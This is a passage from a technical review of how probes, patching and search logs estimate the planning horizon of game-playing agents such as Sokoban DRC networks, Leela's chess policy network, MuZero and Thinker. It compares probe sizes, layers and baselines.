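The Sokoban agents look far less predictable when the probe has to name the action at an exact time. Bush and colleagues' probes for the next ten actions only just beat the observation baseline, and the researchers attribute even that small advantage to clues in the square-by-square plan. A linear probe would struggle here even if every arrow in the plan were correct. To find the agent's next move, the probe has to locate the agent and read the arrow on that square, then follow it to the next square to find the move after that, and so on. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't choose which arrow to read based on where the agent is.

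Following the arrows would not always give the right answer either. Suppose the agent is in a dead-end corridor with three squares in a row, A, B and C, and walks from A to C and back to A. At the start, the agent-direction label is "right" on A, "right" on B and "left" on C, because it records only the direction in which the agent next leaves each square. The arrows lead from A to B to C and back to B, but then to C again instead of A, and the predicted path keeps going back and forth between B and C. Box routes have this problem less often, since the agent can't pull a box back the way it came.

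The network does have one signal tied to an exact time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies eight channels devoted to the agent's next action, two for each direction. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that each layer keeps for every square. The eight channels predict the next action almost perfectly but are no use for predicting later ones. For this DRC design, a time-indexed reading therefore gives a horizon of about one step, compared with fifty for the square-indexed reading.

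### Separate channels for near and distant moves

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also found that some of the network's channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, while others represent moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The study read the channels directly, without training a probe, and measured this with the AUC, the probability that a channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than on one where it won't. Short-term channels have a high AUC for the first ten steps, and long-term channels have a high AUC from there until the end of the episode.

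In the study's list of channels, 7 of the 20 for box movement are long-term, but only 1 of the 10 for the agent's movement is. This is the most direct evidence that the network encodes pushes further ahead than footsteps. The exact numbers are less certain, because another table in the same paper gives a total of five long-term channels for this network. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. Each had two to five long-term channels and 26 to 31 short-term ones.

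The separation is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so only the strongest direction survives on each square. So the network stores the second push in a long-term channel, where this suppression doesn't apply. Once the agent has made the first push, the suppression stops and the second push moves into the short-term channel.

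The AUC can't be compared directly with the 90% figure. At exactly fifty steps ahead, at most one square on the board has a push. An AUC of 0.95 means that this square is more active than about 95% of the others, so on a board of 64 squares, about three are more active than it is. A channel could therefore pass the study's threshold of 0.95 even if its most active square is usually the wrong one.

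The long-term channels also show that the fifty-step figure could be an underestimate, because the network already represents second pushes that the box-direction label leaves out. Adding a label for the second push from each square would let us measure how much of the plan the probe misses.

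## Chess: the third, fifth and seventh moves of the best line

Unlike in Sokoban, an opponent makes every second move in chess, so a network that looks ahead has to anticipate the opponent's replies as well as its own moves. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on Leela's policy network to find the third ply of the principal variation, which is the player's second move. The probe found the right landing square in 92% of test puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the fifth and seventh plies, where the evidence is weaker.

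The puzzles come from Lichess, and in each one the player has a single winning move at every turn. Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000, the ones that Leela solves and a much smaller network doesn't, so the results come from sharp tactical positions and may not carry over to ordinary ones. In one puzzle, White's knight moves to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate.

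### A probe modelled on an attention head

Jenner and colleagues first considered probing for future board positions. In a post about their paper, Jenner explains that this is hard because a linear probe works only if its label encodes the board in much the same way as the network does, and because several future boards may be plausible at once. Single moves are simpler labels, and the researchers used one attention head to find where to probe for them.

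The researchers found this head with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a copy with one small change, such as a missing pawn, that made the winning move a bad one. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time in the first run with its output from the second, and measured how much less likely Leela became to play the winning move. Head 12 in layer 12, called L12H12, had a much larger effect than any other (the fifteen layers are numbered from 0).

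An attention head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, that set how much information one square takes from the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one for the first move's landing square taking information from the third move's landing square. In the example, that weight links g6 to h4.

The probe computes its scores the way the head does, but with new weights trained to find the third move's landing square:

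1. Take the 768 activations at t1, the square where the first move lands, and multiply them by a learned matrix V. This reduces them to 32 numbers.
2. Do the same for each of the 64 squares y with a second learned matrix, U.
3. Multiply the two lists of 32 numbers item by item and add up the products. This gives a score for each square.
4. Turn the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and predict the most probable square.

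In symbols, with h for the activations at a square and t3 for the third move's landing square:

s_y = (U h_y) · (V h_t1)

Pr(t3 = y) = exp(s_y) / Σ_z exp(s_z)

In this invented example, each square reduces to a list of two numbers instead of 32: g6 to (2, 1), h4 to (3, 0), d4 to (0, 2) and e5 to (−1, 1). The scores are 6 for h4, 2 for d4 and −1 for e5. If these were the only candidates, the probe would give h4 a probability of 98%. The published formula also adds the same learned constant to every score, which doesn't change the probabilities.

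The probe is bilinear, meaning that its score is linear in the activations of each of the two squares. A linear probe would score h4 from h4's activations alone. The bilinear probe measures how well h4 matches g6, so it can in principle tell the follow-up to this first move from moves that belong to other lines. It needs the first move's landing square, which comes from Leela's own choice of move. It has 49,152 weights, about 300 times as many as the box probe of Bush and colleagues. Using sizes other than 32 made little difference.

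### What the 92% covers

The paper's abstract describes the probe as predicting "the optimal move 2 turns ahead" with 92% accuracy. In the results section, the 92% (plus or minus 1) is the accuracy for the move's landing square, using activations after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues trained a second probe of the same form to find the starting square. In the example, the first probe should find h4 and the second should find d4.

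The second probe was trained with the true landing square but is tested with the first probe's prediction. This mismatch doesn't lower the score for complete moves, since a wrong landing square makes the move wrong whatever the second probe does. The paper reports no accuracy for the second probe or for complete moves, but complete moves can be right at most 92% of the time. If the second probe found the correct starting square in 95% of the cases where the landing square was right, about 87% of complete moves would be right. The actual drop from 92% may be smaller, because often only one or two pieces can reach a given square.

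A probe of the same form is 15% accurate (plus or minus 2 points) on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, compared with 1.6% for guessing among 64 squares. The untrained copy still passes information about the board through its random weights, and the probe still starts from the first move's landing square. The 15% therefore roughly measures what such a probe can work out from the position and the first move without Leela's training.

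Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the experiment on the same network and reported 90% accuracy on the third move across 23,601 solved puzzles. They don't specify whether the starting square also had to be right. Accuracy was 79% on another 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its intermediate layers favours the correct move. The probe can therefore find the third move of the best line even when Leela doesn't play the first, but testing only on solved puzzles seems to raise the score. Some of the drop may come from the positions themselves, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on them.

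The 92% also depends heavily on sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it, as with the knight on g6. Before selection, the share was 47%. Jenner and colleagues report that their results are generally much stronger when the two moves share a square, so the probe could be much less accurate on the other puzzles. If it were perfect on the 83%, it would need only 53% on the rest to reach 92% overall.

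### Counting plies and sorting puzzles

Chess players usually count a move by White and the reply by Black as one move. Both papers use "move" for a single ply (one player's turn) and count the player's upcoming move as the first. The third, fifth and seventh moves are therefore two, four and six plies ahead. Cruz writes that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead", which a chess player would call three moves ahead because the seventh move is the player's own fourth.

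Cruz also introduced a notation that sorts puzzles by which moves share a landing square. Each ply gets a digit for its landing square, and the squares are numbered in order of first appearance. In the example, the knight and the pawn both land on g6 (square 1) and the rook lands on h4 (square 2), so the puzzle belongs to set 112. In set 123, every move lands on a new square. Set 1123456 has seven plies, and only the first two share a square. The notation leaves out starting squares because changing the activations there had little direct effect on Leela's choice.

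For three and five plies, Cruz reused the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues. For seven plies, Cruz loosened the filters and found about 2,200 suitable puzzles in Lichess's collection of four million.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Cruz plots the probe results by layer but does not list the accuracies as numbers. The published curves cover two puzzle sets, 12345 for the opponent's moves and 1123456 for the seventh ply.

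| Ply | Who moves | Plies ahead | How well a probe finds the landing square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opponent | 1 | High accuracy, but an untrained network also does fairly well |
| 3 | Player | 2 | High accuracy (92% for Jenner and colleagues, over all puzzle types) |
| 4 | Opponent | 3 | Lower than for the fifth ply |
| 5 | Player | 4 | Lower than for the third ply |
| 7 | Player | 6 | Slightly better than on an untrained network |

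The untrained network's curves are highest for the first two plies. Cruz suggests this reflects common patterns in chess openings. A simpler reason may be that the pieces making these moves are mostly still where the board shows them, so the position alone narrows down where they can go. Later moves start from positions that the current board doesn't show.

Probe accuracy generally rises through the layers, peaks around layer 13 and drops sharply after the last layer. The output stage of Leela's policy network uses the last layer's activations only to score the immediate move, so information about later moves has little use there. Probing only the last layer would underestimate the decodable horizon.

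The seventh ply is a borderline case. Cruz concludes in the main text that Leela considers moves up to the seventh, but reports in an appendix that the probe for the seventh move does only slightly better than it does on an untrained network. Patching the seventh move's landing square also has a small effect in most of the puzzle sets. The decodable horizon is six plies if any reliable gap over the untrained network counts, but probably four if the gap has to be wide.

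The seventh-ply result may look worse than it should because the labels come from the best line of play, not from Leela's own later choices. Cruz kept a seven-ply puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but did not apply this test to the later ones. If Leela expects a different fifth or seventh move, a probe that reads its expectation correctly is still scored as wrong.

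The other problem is the small amount of training data. If Cruz kept the original 70% training split, each seventh-ply probe had at most about 1,540 training puzzles, compared with about 15,750 for the original third-ply probe. A probe with 49,152 weights can easily overfit that few examples. The shortage can't fully explain the decline with distance, though, because the third, fifth and seventh plies in set 1123456 come from the same puzzles.

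### Why the opponent's moves show up in probes but not in patching

Probes decode the opponent's landing squares with high accuracy, but patching those squares barely affects Leela's choice. Cruz found no puzzle set in which a second or fourth move that landed on a different square from the other moves had a significant direct effect. The player's third move has a large effect in many puzzles, and so does the fifth in some sets.

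One explanation from Jenner and colleagues is that the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, because they kept only those in which the small network gave the reply at least 50% probability. Patching can detect only information that differs between the original puzzle and the altered copy. If the same obvious reply follows on both boards, the activations that encode it will be nearly identical, and swapping them will have little effect. A probe can still read the reply because it doesn't depend on that difference.

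Their other explanation is that overlooking the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. A player who misses that the pawn can take the knight on g6 will like the knight move at least as much as before, but one who misses the rook's move to h4 will see only a lost knight. Removing information about the player's own later moves should therefore weaken the network's preference for the first move far more than removing information about the opponent's reply.

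Cruz adds that the network may use the opponent's moves less directly. Patching one square at a time can miss information spread over several squares, and nobody has tested how much of the asymmetry this accounts for.

The fourth ply may be harder to decode than the fifth simply because Lichess guarantees a single winning move for the player at every turn, but not for the opponent. The filters make the opponent's first reply predictable but don't cover the second, which is the fourth ply. Suppose the opponent's king is in check and can escape to either of two squares, and the same rook move gives mate in both cases. The fifth ply is then certain, while the fourth could be either king move. Cruz instead takes the result as a sign that Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly than its own.

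Whatever the cause, the accuracy curve dips at the fourth ply and recovers at the fifth. If the threshold fell inside that dip, a researcher who takes the largest distance above the threshold would report a decodable horizon of four plies, while one who stops at the first dip would report two. Plotting the player's moves and the opponent's moves separately would avoid the problem.

### Sacrifices, recaptures and checkmates

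How much the fifth landing square matters depends on what happens just before it. Cruz compared sets that begin in the same way, with a piece that the opponent takes at once:

| Puzzle set | What happens in plies three to five | Effect of patching the fifth landing square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
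| 11233 | The player takes the piece that the opponent just moved | Barely any |

The order is the same for the third ply, where set 112 shows the largest effect, then 123, then 122. It is less clear for the seventh, where 112 and 123 have about the same effect. The strong effect for sacrifices makes sense, because giving up a piece is a mistake unless something good follows, so the follow-up has to influence the decision. Cruz doesn't explain why recaptures have the least effect. Taking a piece that has just landed within reach may be so obvious that Leela doesn't need to work it out in advance.

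The attention heads that matter most also vary between sets. L12H12 is the most important head in set 112 but matters less in the others, and no single head stands out in sets 122 and 123. L12H12 seems to respond to the same sacrifice pattern whether it occurs in plies one to three, three to five or five to seven. Cruz infers from this that Leela reuses one mechanism at several distances. Set 12334 is an exception. The pattern predicts a link from the fifth square, but the head mostly links the third square to the first.

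Jenner and colleagues copied the probe's form from L12H12, so the probe may work best on sacrifices and miss information that Leela carries by other routes. A shorter decodable horizon on other puzzles wouldn't necessarily mean that Leela looks less far ahead in them.

When Cruz switched off individual attention weights, L12H12 mattered more in puzzles whose line ends in mate, and another head, L12H17, mattered more in the others. In one hand-built position with two ways to force mate in two, Leela chose neither, but L12H12 still attended weakly, mainly to the squares of the two mating lines.

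A nearby mate could plausibly lengthen the decodable horizon, because a check leaves the opponent few legal replies and makes the rest of the line easier to predict. The experiments don't show this directly. Cruz has no separate probe curves for mating and non-mating lines, and the comparison between sacrifices and recaptures also relies on patching. The patching results show that Leela processes the puzzle types differently, but they don't measure how many plies a probe can decode in each type.

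### Two lines at once

Labels taken from the principal variation cover only one line of play. Cruz looked for a second line in 609 puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted the continuation of each with fairly high confidence. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if Leela takes both continuations into account.

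The effects were small, and the four puzzle sets that Cruz plots contain 36 to 111 puzzles each. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela noticeably favoured one of the two moves, which may have weakened the result. If the result holds up, the probe's accuracy curve describes only part of what Leela computes about the future.

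## Agents with an explicit world model

Agents with an explicit world model simulate future moves one at a time before acting, so a researcher can log every simulated move and compare the search depth with the decodable horizon. The Sokoban agents and Leela's policy network don't allow this check, because they have no search depth to look up. If a probe found a decodable horizon of twenty steps in an agent whose log showed that it never simulated more than five, something other than the simulation would have to account for the rest.

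### How MuZero searches

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three learned functions:

s^0 = h(o_1, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a block of numbers that represents the current position. Given a hidden state and a possible action, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state. f returns a probability for each action, along with a value that estimates the rewards still to come. Unrolling the model means applying g repeatedly, so s^5 represents the position after five imagined moves.

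Before each real move, MuZero runs 800 simulations in Go, chess and shogi, and 50 in Atari video games. A simulation starts at the present position and follows the most promising actions until it reaches one that the search has not yet tried there. MuZero then applies g once to add the new position to its search tree, estimates the position's value with f, and updates the average value of every action along the path. The most promising action is the one with the highest score:

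score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, P(a) is the probability that f gave a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the sum of N(a) over all actions at that position. The factor c stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size.

In an invented example, MuZero's search has run 16 simulations. Eleven began with move A, which has an average value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5. Five began with move B, which has a value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3. None began with move C, which has a probability of 0.2. The scores are 0.81 for A, 0.75 for B and 1.00 for C, so the search tries C next. If C turns out to have a value of 0.1, its score drops to about 0.6 and the search goes back to A, having examined a line that MuZero will probably never play.

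After the last simulation, MuZero draws its real move at random, favouring the moves it tried most often. The log of a search can therefore give several different depths. Suppose that 30 of 50 simulations start with the same move, and that the most visited moves at the next four steps have 18, 9, 4 and 1 visits. The most visited line is five moves long, but only one simulation reached its last move. Another simulation may have gone eight moves down a line that the search then abandoned.

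Depth also depends on the game and on the number of simulations. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on five games and reported average tree depths for three. In Go and in Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), the tree is about 15 steps deep with 400 simulations and 30 steps deep with more than 10,000. In Pong, 50 simulations are enough for a depth of 15.

### How Thinker learns to search

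MuZero follows search rules written by its designers, whereas the agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns how to use its world model. It takes 19 imaginary steps before each real one, each time choosing an action to simulate and whether to return to the present position afterwards. The world model gives the predicted reward and value, and also summarizes how often the agent has tried each action and how well the simulated lines turned out. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so the agent benefits from them only if they lead to better real moves.

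Chung, Anokhin and Krueger stop every simulated line after five moves, because a learned model may be inaccurate further out. Thinker's maximum search depth is therefore known from its settings. Nineteen steps are enough for three lines of five moves and one of four. In one Sokoban level they illustrate, the agent simulates four lines that push different boxes towards targets, then follows the third line for its next five real moves. The agent also learned to abandon a simulated line once it reaches a position that it can't undo.

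With its world model, Thinker solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels after training on 50 million frames, while the same training algorithm without the world model solved 56.7%.

Even this known depth is not quite the planning horizon. The agent judges a simulated line of n further moves by its return:

r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^n r_n + γ^{n+1} v_n

The last term, v_n, is the model's estimate of all reward after the line ends. If a level becomes unsolvable on the fifth move, v_n can lower the return, even though the lost reward would have come thirty moves later. MuZero's search uses values in the same way. The agent takes the distant future into account as a single number, without working out which moves lead there. A decodable horizon somewhat longer than the search depth would therefore not prove the probe wrong.

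The number of steps in a plan can also differ from the number of decisions. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player chooses where to jump only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan covers a single decision. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger found no advantage for Thinker there.

### Predicting the next five moves of four agents

The predictors described earlier, which had to get five actions in a row right, come from Chung and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without explicit world models. They trained four types of agent to play Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, while a DRC agent has no world model but behaves as if it plans. The researchers class the fourth, IMPALA (named after its training algorithm), as non-planning because it has no world model and doesn't behave like a planner.

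For each agent, they trained a deep network to predict the next five actions from the current board and the current action. They then added the agent's inner state to the inputs and measured how much the predictions improved. They did the same for the event label, which records whether the agent will stand on a blue square within five steps.

| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Gain for the next five actions | Gain for the blue square |
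|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The line its search visited most | Large (from 40% to 87%) | Large |
| Thinker | All its simulated lines | Large | Large |
| DRC | The hidden states of its recurrent network | Moderate | None |
| IMPALA | The last layer of its convolutional network | Moderate or minimal | None |

The paper gives a number only for MuZero's gain and shows the other agents' scores in charts. Chung and colleagues describe IMPALA's gain as moderate in the paper, as they do DRC's, but as minimal in their slides. If errors were independent, MuZero's figures would correspond to about 83% accuracy per action without the plan and 97% with it.

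In the remaining 13% of sequences, MuZero may have revised its plan in a later search, and the last moves of its most visited line may be based on only a few simulations, so these sequences don't show that the plan was hard to read.

MuZero's explicit plan helped the predictor far more than DRC's hidden states did. MuZero's most visited line is already a list of actions, so the predictor only has to learn how closely the agent follows it, while DRC's hidden states are thousands of numbers that the predictor has to learn to interpret. The comparison therefore measures how usable each agent's inner state is after limited training, and doesn't show that MuZero plans further ahead than DRC.

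Chung and colleagues suggest that hidden states didn't help with the blue square because the agents ignore it. That explanation seems incomplete, because the predictor's input includes the square's position on the board. If the predictor could decode the agent's route from the hidden states, it could determine whether the route crosses the square. The obstacle for the DRC agent may be that its stored routes don't include the step on which it will reach a square.

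### Why simulation predicts well without measuring foresight

Another way to predict what an agent will do is to run it in a simulation. For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model, let the agent play inside it, and gave the predictor the resulting rollouts instead of the agent's inner state. When the world model was accurate, this worked better than predicting MuZero and Thinker from their plans.

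A high score from this method is not evidence of planning, because it can come from the simulator's ability to predict the agent's moves. A perfect simulator can predict the next hundred moves of an agent that reacts only to the square in front of it, even though that agent's planning horizon is about one step. A probe too small to simulate anything avoids this problem.

Simulation also depends more on the quality of the world model than reading inner states does. Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller world model, with a game that includes randomness, and with a version in which the agent sees only part of the state. Reading inner states generally held up better in these conditions. They attribute this to training, since MuZero and Thinker learn to act with an imperfect model, while DRC and IMPALA are first run in one when the researchers simulate them.

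### Stored plans or convenient features

Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain from the hidden states of DRC and IMPALA. The hidden states may contain a plan, or they may contain features of the present board, such as which boxes are stuck, that are easier to learn from than the raw picture. Such features would improve a predictor even if the agent had computed nothing about its future moves.

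IMPALA's last convolutional layer is a function of what the agent sees, so if the predictor sees the same thing, the layer can't add information. It can only present that information in a more usable form. The gain could still come from a plan, because a plan worked out from the board is also a more usable form of the board. To tell whether it does, a researcher has to find out what the features describe, and a small probe with labels for future moves does that better than a deep predictor.

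Bush and colleagues found that editing the planned routes inside their DRC agent changes its behaviour, so at least some of the DRC gain probably comes from stored plans. Their linear probes had little success predicting the agent's actions at exact steps, but a deep predictor may be able to follow a stored route from square to square.

The IMPALA result is still open to interpretation. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained also has no world model, yet its decodable horizon was long. An agent that Chung and colleagues class as non-planning might therefore still encode future moves, so the label shouldn't count as evidence that its planning horizon is short.

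### Simulated moves that never happen

A search log can overstate how much of its real future an agent has worked out. Most simulated lines start with moves the agent rejects, and some contain impossible moves. MuZero checks move legality only at the current position, not inside the search tree. In a Gomoku search that Guei and colleagues decoded, one line places a stone on an occupied point, and others continue after Black has won.

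Search lines that run past the end of the game become more common in the last few moves and in larger searches. They do little harm to MuZero's play, because its value estimates stay accurate for about ten steps after the end. But they affect any comparison between search depth and the horizon a probe can decode, because with four moves left in the game, a search can go fifteen steps deep while a probe has only four moves to predict.

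A probe's labels record the moves that the agent makes, so it is better to compare the probe with the part of the simulated tree that the agent goes on to follow than with the deepest simulated line. For MuZero, the length of that part is the number of moves on the most visited line that match the real game before the two diverge. Suppose the search reaches depth 15 but MuZero usually follows its preferred line for only six moves. A probe that decodes six moves would then have recovered nearly all the information in the search about what the agent will do.

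In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2020) found that shallow search in MuZero often performs as well as deeper search. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero plays Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy that f outputs before any search. They suggest that the network has absorbed the benefits of search during training. If so, the network, like Leela's policy network, already contains some of what the agent takes into account about the future before the search begins, and the search log doesn't show it.

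### How far a learned model stays accurate

Even a line that the agent follows may not match the real game, because the model's errors accumulate as it unrolls. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's model on sequences of five moves, as did Guei and colleagues, but searches go much deeper.

Guei and colleagues made the drift visible by training a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. Unlike a probe, the decoder was trained together with MuZero, which pushed the hidden states to keep information that the agent might otherwise have dropped. The researchers compared two pictures of the same future position, one decoded after encoding the real position k moves later, and the other after encoding the present position and unrolling the model through the k real moves. Errors that appear only in the second picture come from the model.

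In Go and Gomoku, the unrolled pictures remain good for a few steps and are blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects disappear earlier, and pictures unrolled from the start of the game stop matching the real game. Some Atari errors don't come from unrolling. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the decoder can't show the ball even when it works from the real future frame.

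*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures the drift in rewards instead of pictures. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on Breakout and two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. For sequences of h actions, they compared the discounted sum of real rewards with the sum the model predicted. On the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily up to the sequence length used in training, which was five steps in Breakout and ten in the other tasks. Part of this growth occurs because longer sums include more prediction errors.

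He and colleagues also ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other tasks, by how likely the agent was to take it. The error was larger for less likely sequences. The model is thus least reliable on sequences the agent never plays, which make up much of a wide search. When they stopped using P(a) to guide the search, so that it treated all actions as equally promising, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The learned probabilities save time and also keep the search near sequences the agent is likely to take.

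MuZero plays well despite these errors, and Guei and colleagues explain this with the averaging in the search. If each simulated value is the true value μ plus an error δ, the average over n simulations is

Q = μ + (δ_1 + … + δ_n) / n

Averaging over more unrolled steps cancels errors that go in both directions, but not a constant bias. In Go, the value error was much smaller when averaged over 15 or 30 steps than at a single step. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the model's values were consistently too high or too low, though only within a limited range. These measurements were taken along the moves of real games, so they leave out the unlikely lines of play on which He and colleagues found the largest errors.

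The effect of deeper search on play varies by game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched a search that used the perfect rules, even with 100 times more thinking time than in training. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, Guei and colleagues found that scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. A search log would show greater depth in both cases, but the extra depth made the agent stronger only in Go.

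### Probes on newer world models

Recent work has probed other agents with world models, but not to measure how far ahead they plan. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares versions of a world model that an agent uses to plan on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. For all four versions that worked, linear probes predicted the present state of the task with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Scores for probes of the agent's actions varied by no more than about 0.03, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

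The probes clearly singled out only a fifth version, whose training had failed and which succeeded 2% of the time. These probes decode the present state and the next action, so they aren't direct evidence about distant steps. Still, models with nearly equal probe scores can differ widely in how well an agent plans with them.

Dreamer is a family of agents that train their behaviour on imagined rollouts. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) decodes 50-step rollouts from one of them, DreamerV2, to show what the agent imagines. The 50-step length was chosen for the analysis and is not a search depth. Dreamer uses its rollouts to learn a policy, not to compare moves while it plays, so it has no search depth when it acts.

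No published study appears to have compared an agent's decodable horizon with its known search depth. Chung and colleagues come closest, but they fixed the prediction length at five steps. That is a third of the average search depth that Guei and colleagues report for MuZero in Go with 400 simulations. It is also the maximum length of a simulated line in the original Thinker settings, so if Thinker becomes less predictable past the end of those lines, the drop would begin at the sixth step, which Chung and colleagues did not measure.

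Thinker would suit a direct test. Researchers could train versions with search limits of three, five and ten moves, then plot each version's probe accuracy up to twenty steps ahead. If the curves fell at three, five and ten, the probe would be tracking the search. If they all fell at the same distance, the decoded moves would probably come from information the network already had before it simulated anything. But Thinker's model trains on sequences as long as the limit, so changing the limit also changes the model. Isolating the effect of search depth would require training every version's model on ten-move sequences.

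## How the choice of probe changes the estimate

The result of the Thinker experiment would depend on the probe as well as the agent, because a different probe can change the distance at which the accuracy curve falls. Bush and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of this. They trained probes of four sizes on all three layers of one Sokoban agent, with an observation baseline for each size.

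Their scores combine all distances, so they don't give a horizon directly. But if one probe scores higher than another at every distance, its curve crosses a fixed threshold at a longer distance, and where the curve is flat, a small difference in accuracy moves the crossing a long way. In the invented example from earlier, accuracy fell from 0.80 at 20 steps to 0.66 at 50. Adding 0.065 to every score, about what a larger probe gained on one of this agent's layers, would move the 80% horizon from 20 steps to about 34.

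### One square or a patch of squares

The smallest probe predicts what will happen on a square from the 32 activations at that square, using 160 weights. The next size up also reads the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. Probes that read 5×5 and 7×7 patches have 4,000 and 7,840, and a 7×7 patch can cover three quarters of the board. The F1 scores for box pushes, with the five classes averaged in the lower rows, are:

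| Class and input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward push, one square | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Upward push, 3×3 patch | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| All five classes, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| All five classes, 3×3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline scores zero for upward pushes because it never answers "up". The raw board encodes each square as one of seven things, such as a wall, a box or an empty target, so the baseline can give at most seven different answers. It answers "never" almost everywhere and "right" for what is probably a box that isn't on a target yet. Its "right" answers are correct 27% of the time, about as often as a guess among four directions. A 3×3 patch also shows whether there are walls next to a box, which rules out some pushes, and the baseline's score for upward pushes rises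 to 0.40.

A larger patch therefore helps the baseline much more than it helps the probe on the activations. At layer 2, the gap between them for all five classes shrinks from 0.68 to 0.42. A researcher who required a gap of 0.5 would conclude that the agent's box plan is decodable with the small probe but not with the larger one, even though the larger probe is more accurate.

Most of this shrinkage happens because a better baseline leaves less room above it. Dividing the gap by that room corrects for this:

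share of room = (A − B) / (1 − B)

Here A is the probe's score and B is the baseline's. The two probes nearly agree at layer 2, where the share is 91% for the one-square probe and 89% for the 3×3 probe. The correction is unreliable when B is close to 1, because a tiny difference in scores then changes the share a lot.

Bush and colleagues conclude from the small gains that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square. This holds well at layer 2 but less clearly at layers 1 and 3, where the larger patch closes about half of the gap between the probe's score and a perfect score. One possible reason is that the network writes some information one square away from where it applies. Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel in their DRC that marks the targets with an F1 of 97.8%, but one square off vertically, so a one-square probe that relied on this channel would look for targets in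 the wrong place. The larger probe may also make its own inferences. If a neighbouring square shows a box arriving from below, a probe that reads both squares can infer that the box will continue upwards, as boxes often do.

Bush and colleagues again report that the 5×5 and 7×7 probes bring only small gains on the activations compared with those on the raw board. A horizon based on the gap between the two would therefore keep shrinking as the patch grows, while one based on a fixed threshold would stay the same or grow slightly.

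Researchers can also decode a network's activations with fewer than 160 weights. For the agent's next move to the left, Taufeeque and colleagues got an F1 of 85.1% from a single channel and 85.0% from a linear probe that combined many. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Its best feature for the same move scored 76.2%, and its features for the four moves averaged 5.9 points below the single channels. Those features would probably give a shorter estimate of the planning horizon than a probe would.

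### Which layer the probe reads

If the threshold is a macro F1 of 0.90 for box pushes, the one-square probe passes only at layer 2, while the 3×3 probe passes at layers 1, 2 and 3. The best layer can also depend on the class. The one-square probe does better at layer 3 than at layer 1 for upward pushes, but better at layer 1 for pushes to the left (0.90 versus 0.81).

The layer matters more in deeper networks. In DRC(9,1), a nine-layer network that Bush and colleagues also trained, probes could reliably decode box pushes only at layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own movements only at layers 8 and 9. In a feed-forward ResNet with 24 blocks, the one-square probes improved until about layer 10 for boxes and about layer 16 for the agent, then got worse. Probing only the last layer of this ResNet would underestimate its horizon, as it would with Leela. Probing only layer 10 would understate how well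 the agent's own path can be decoded compared with the boxes.

A probe can also read all the layers at once. For the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the best single-layer probe for box directions had an F1 of 63.9%, while a probe on all layers had 84.5%. They suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The combined probe predicted 80% of pushes fifty steps ahead, and a single-layer probe would probably have fallen below 80% at a much shorter horizon.

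Combining layers makes sense for measuring what the whole network encodes. It is less suitable for finding out what the network can use at a given point in its computation, because the information the probe combines may never all be present in a single layer. It also enlarges the probe, here to 1,024 inputs for each square, so the baseline should have a comparably rich input.

### What the score counts

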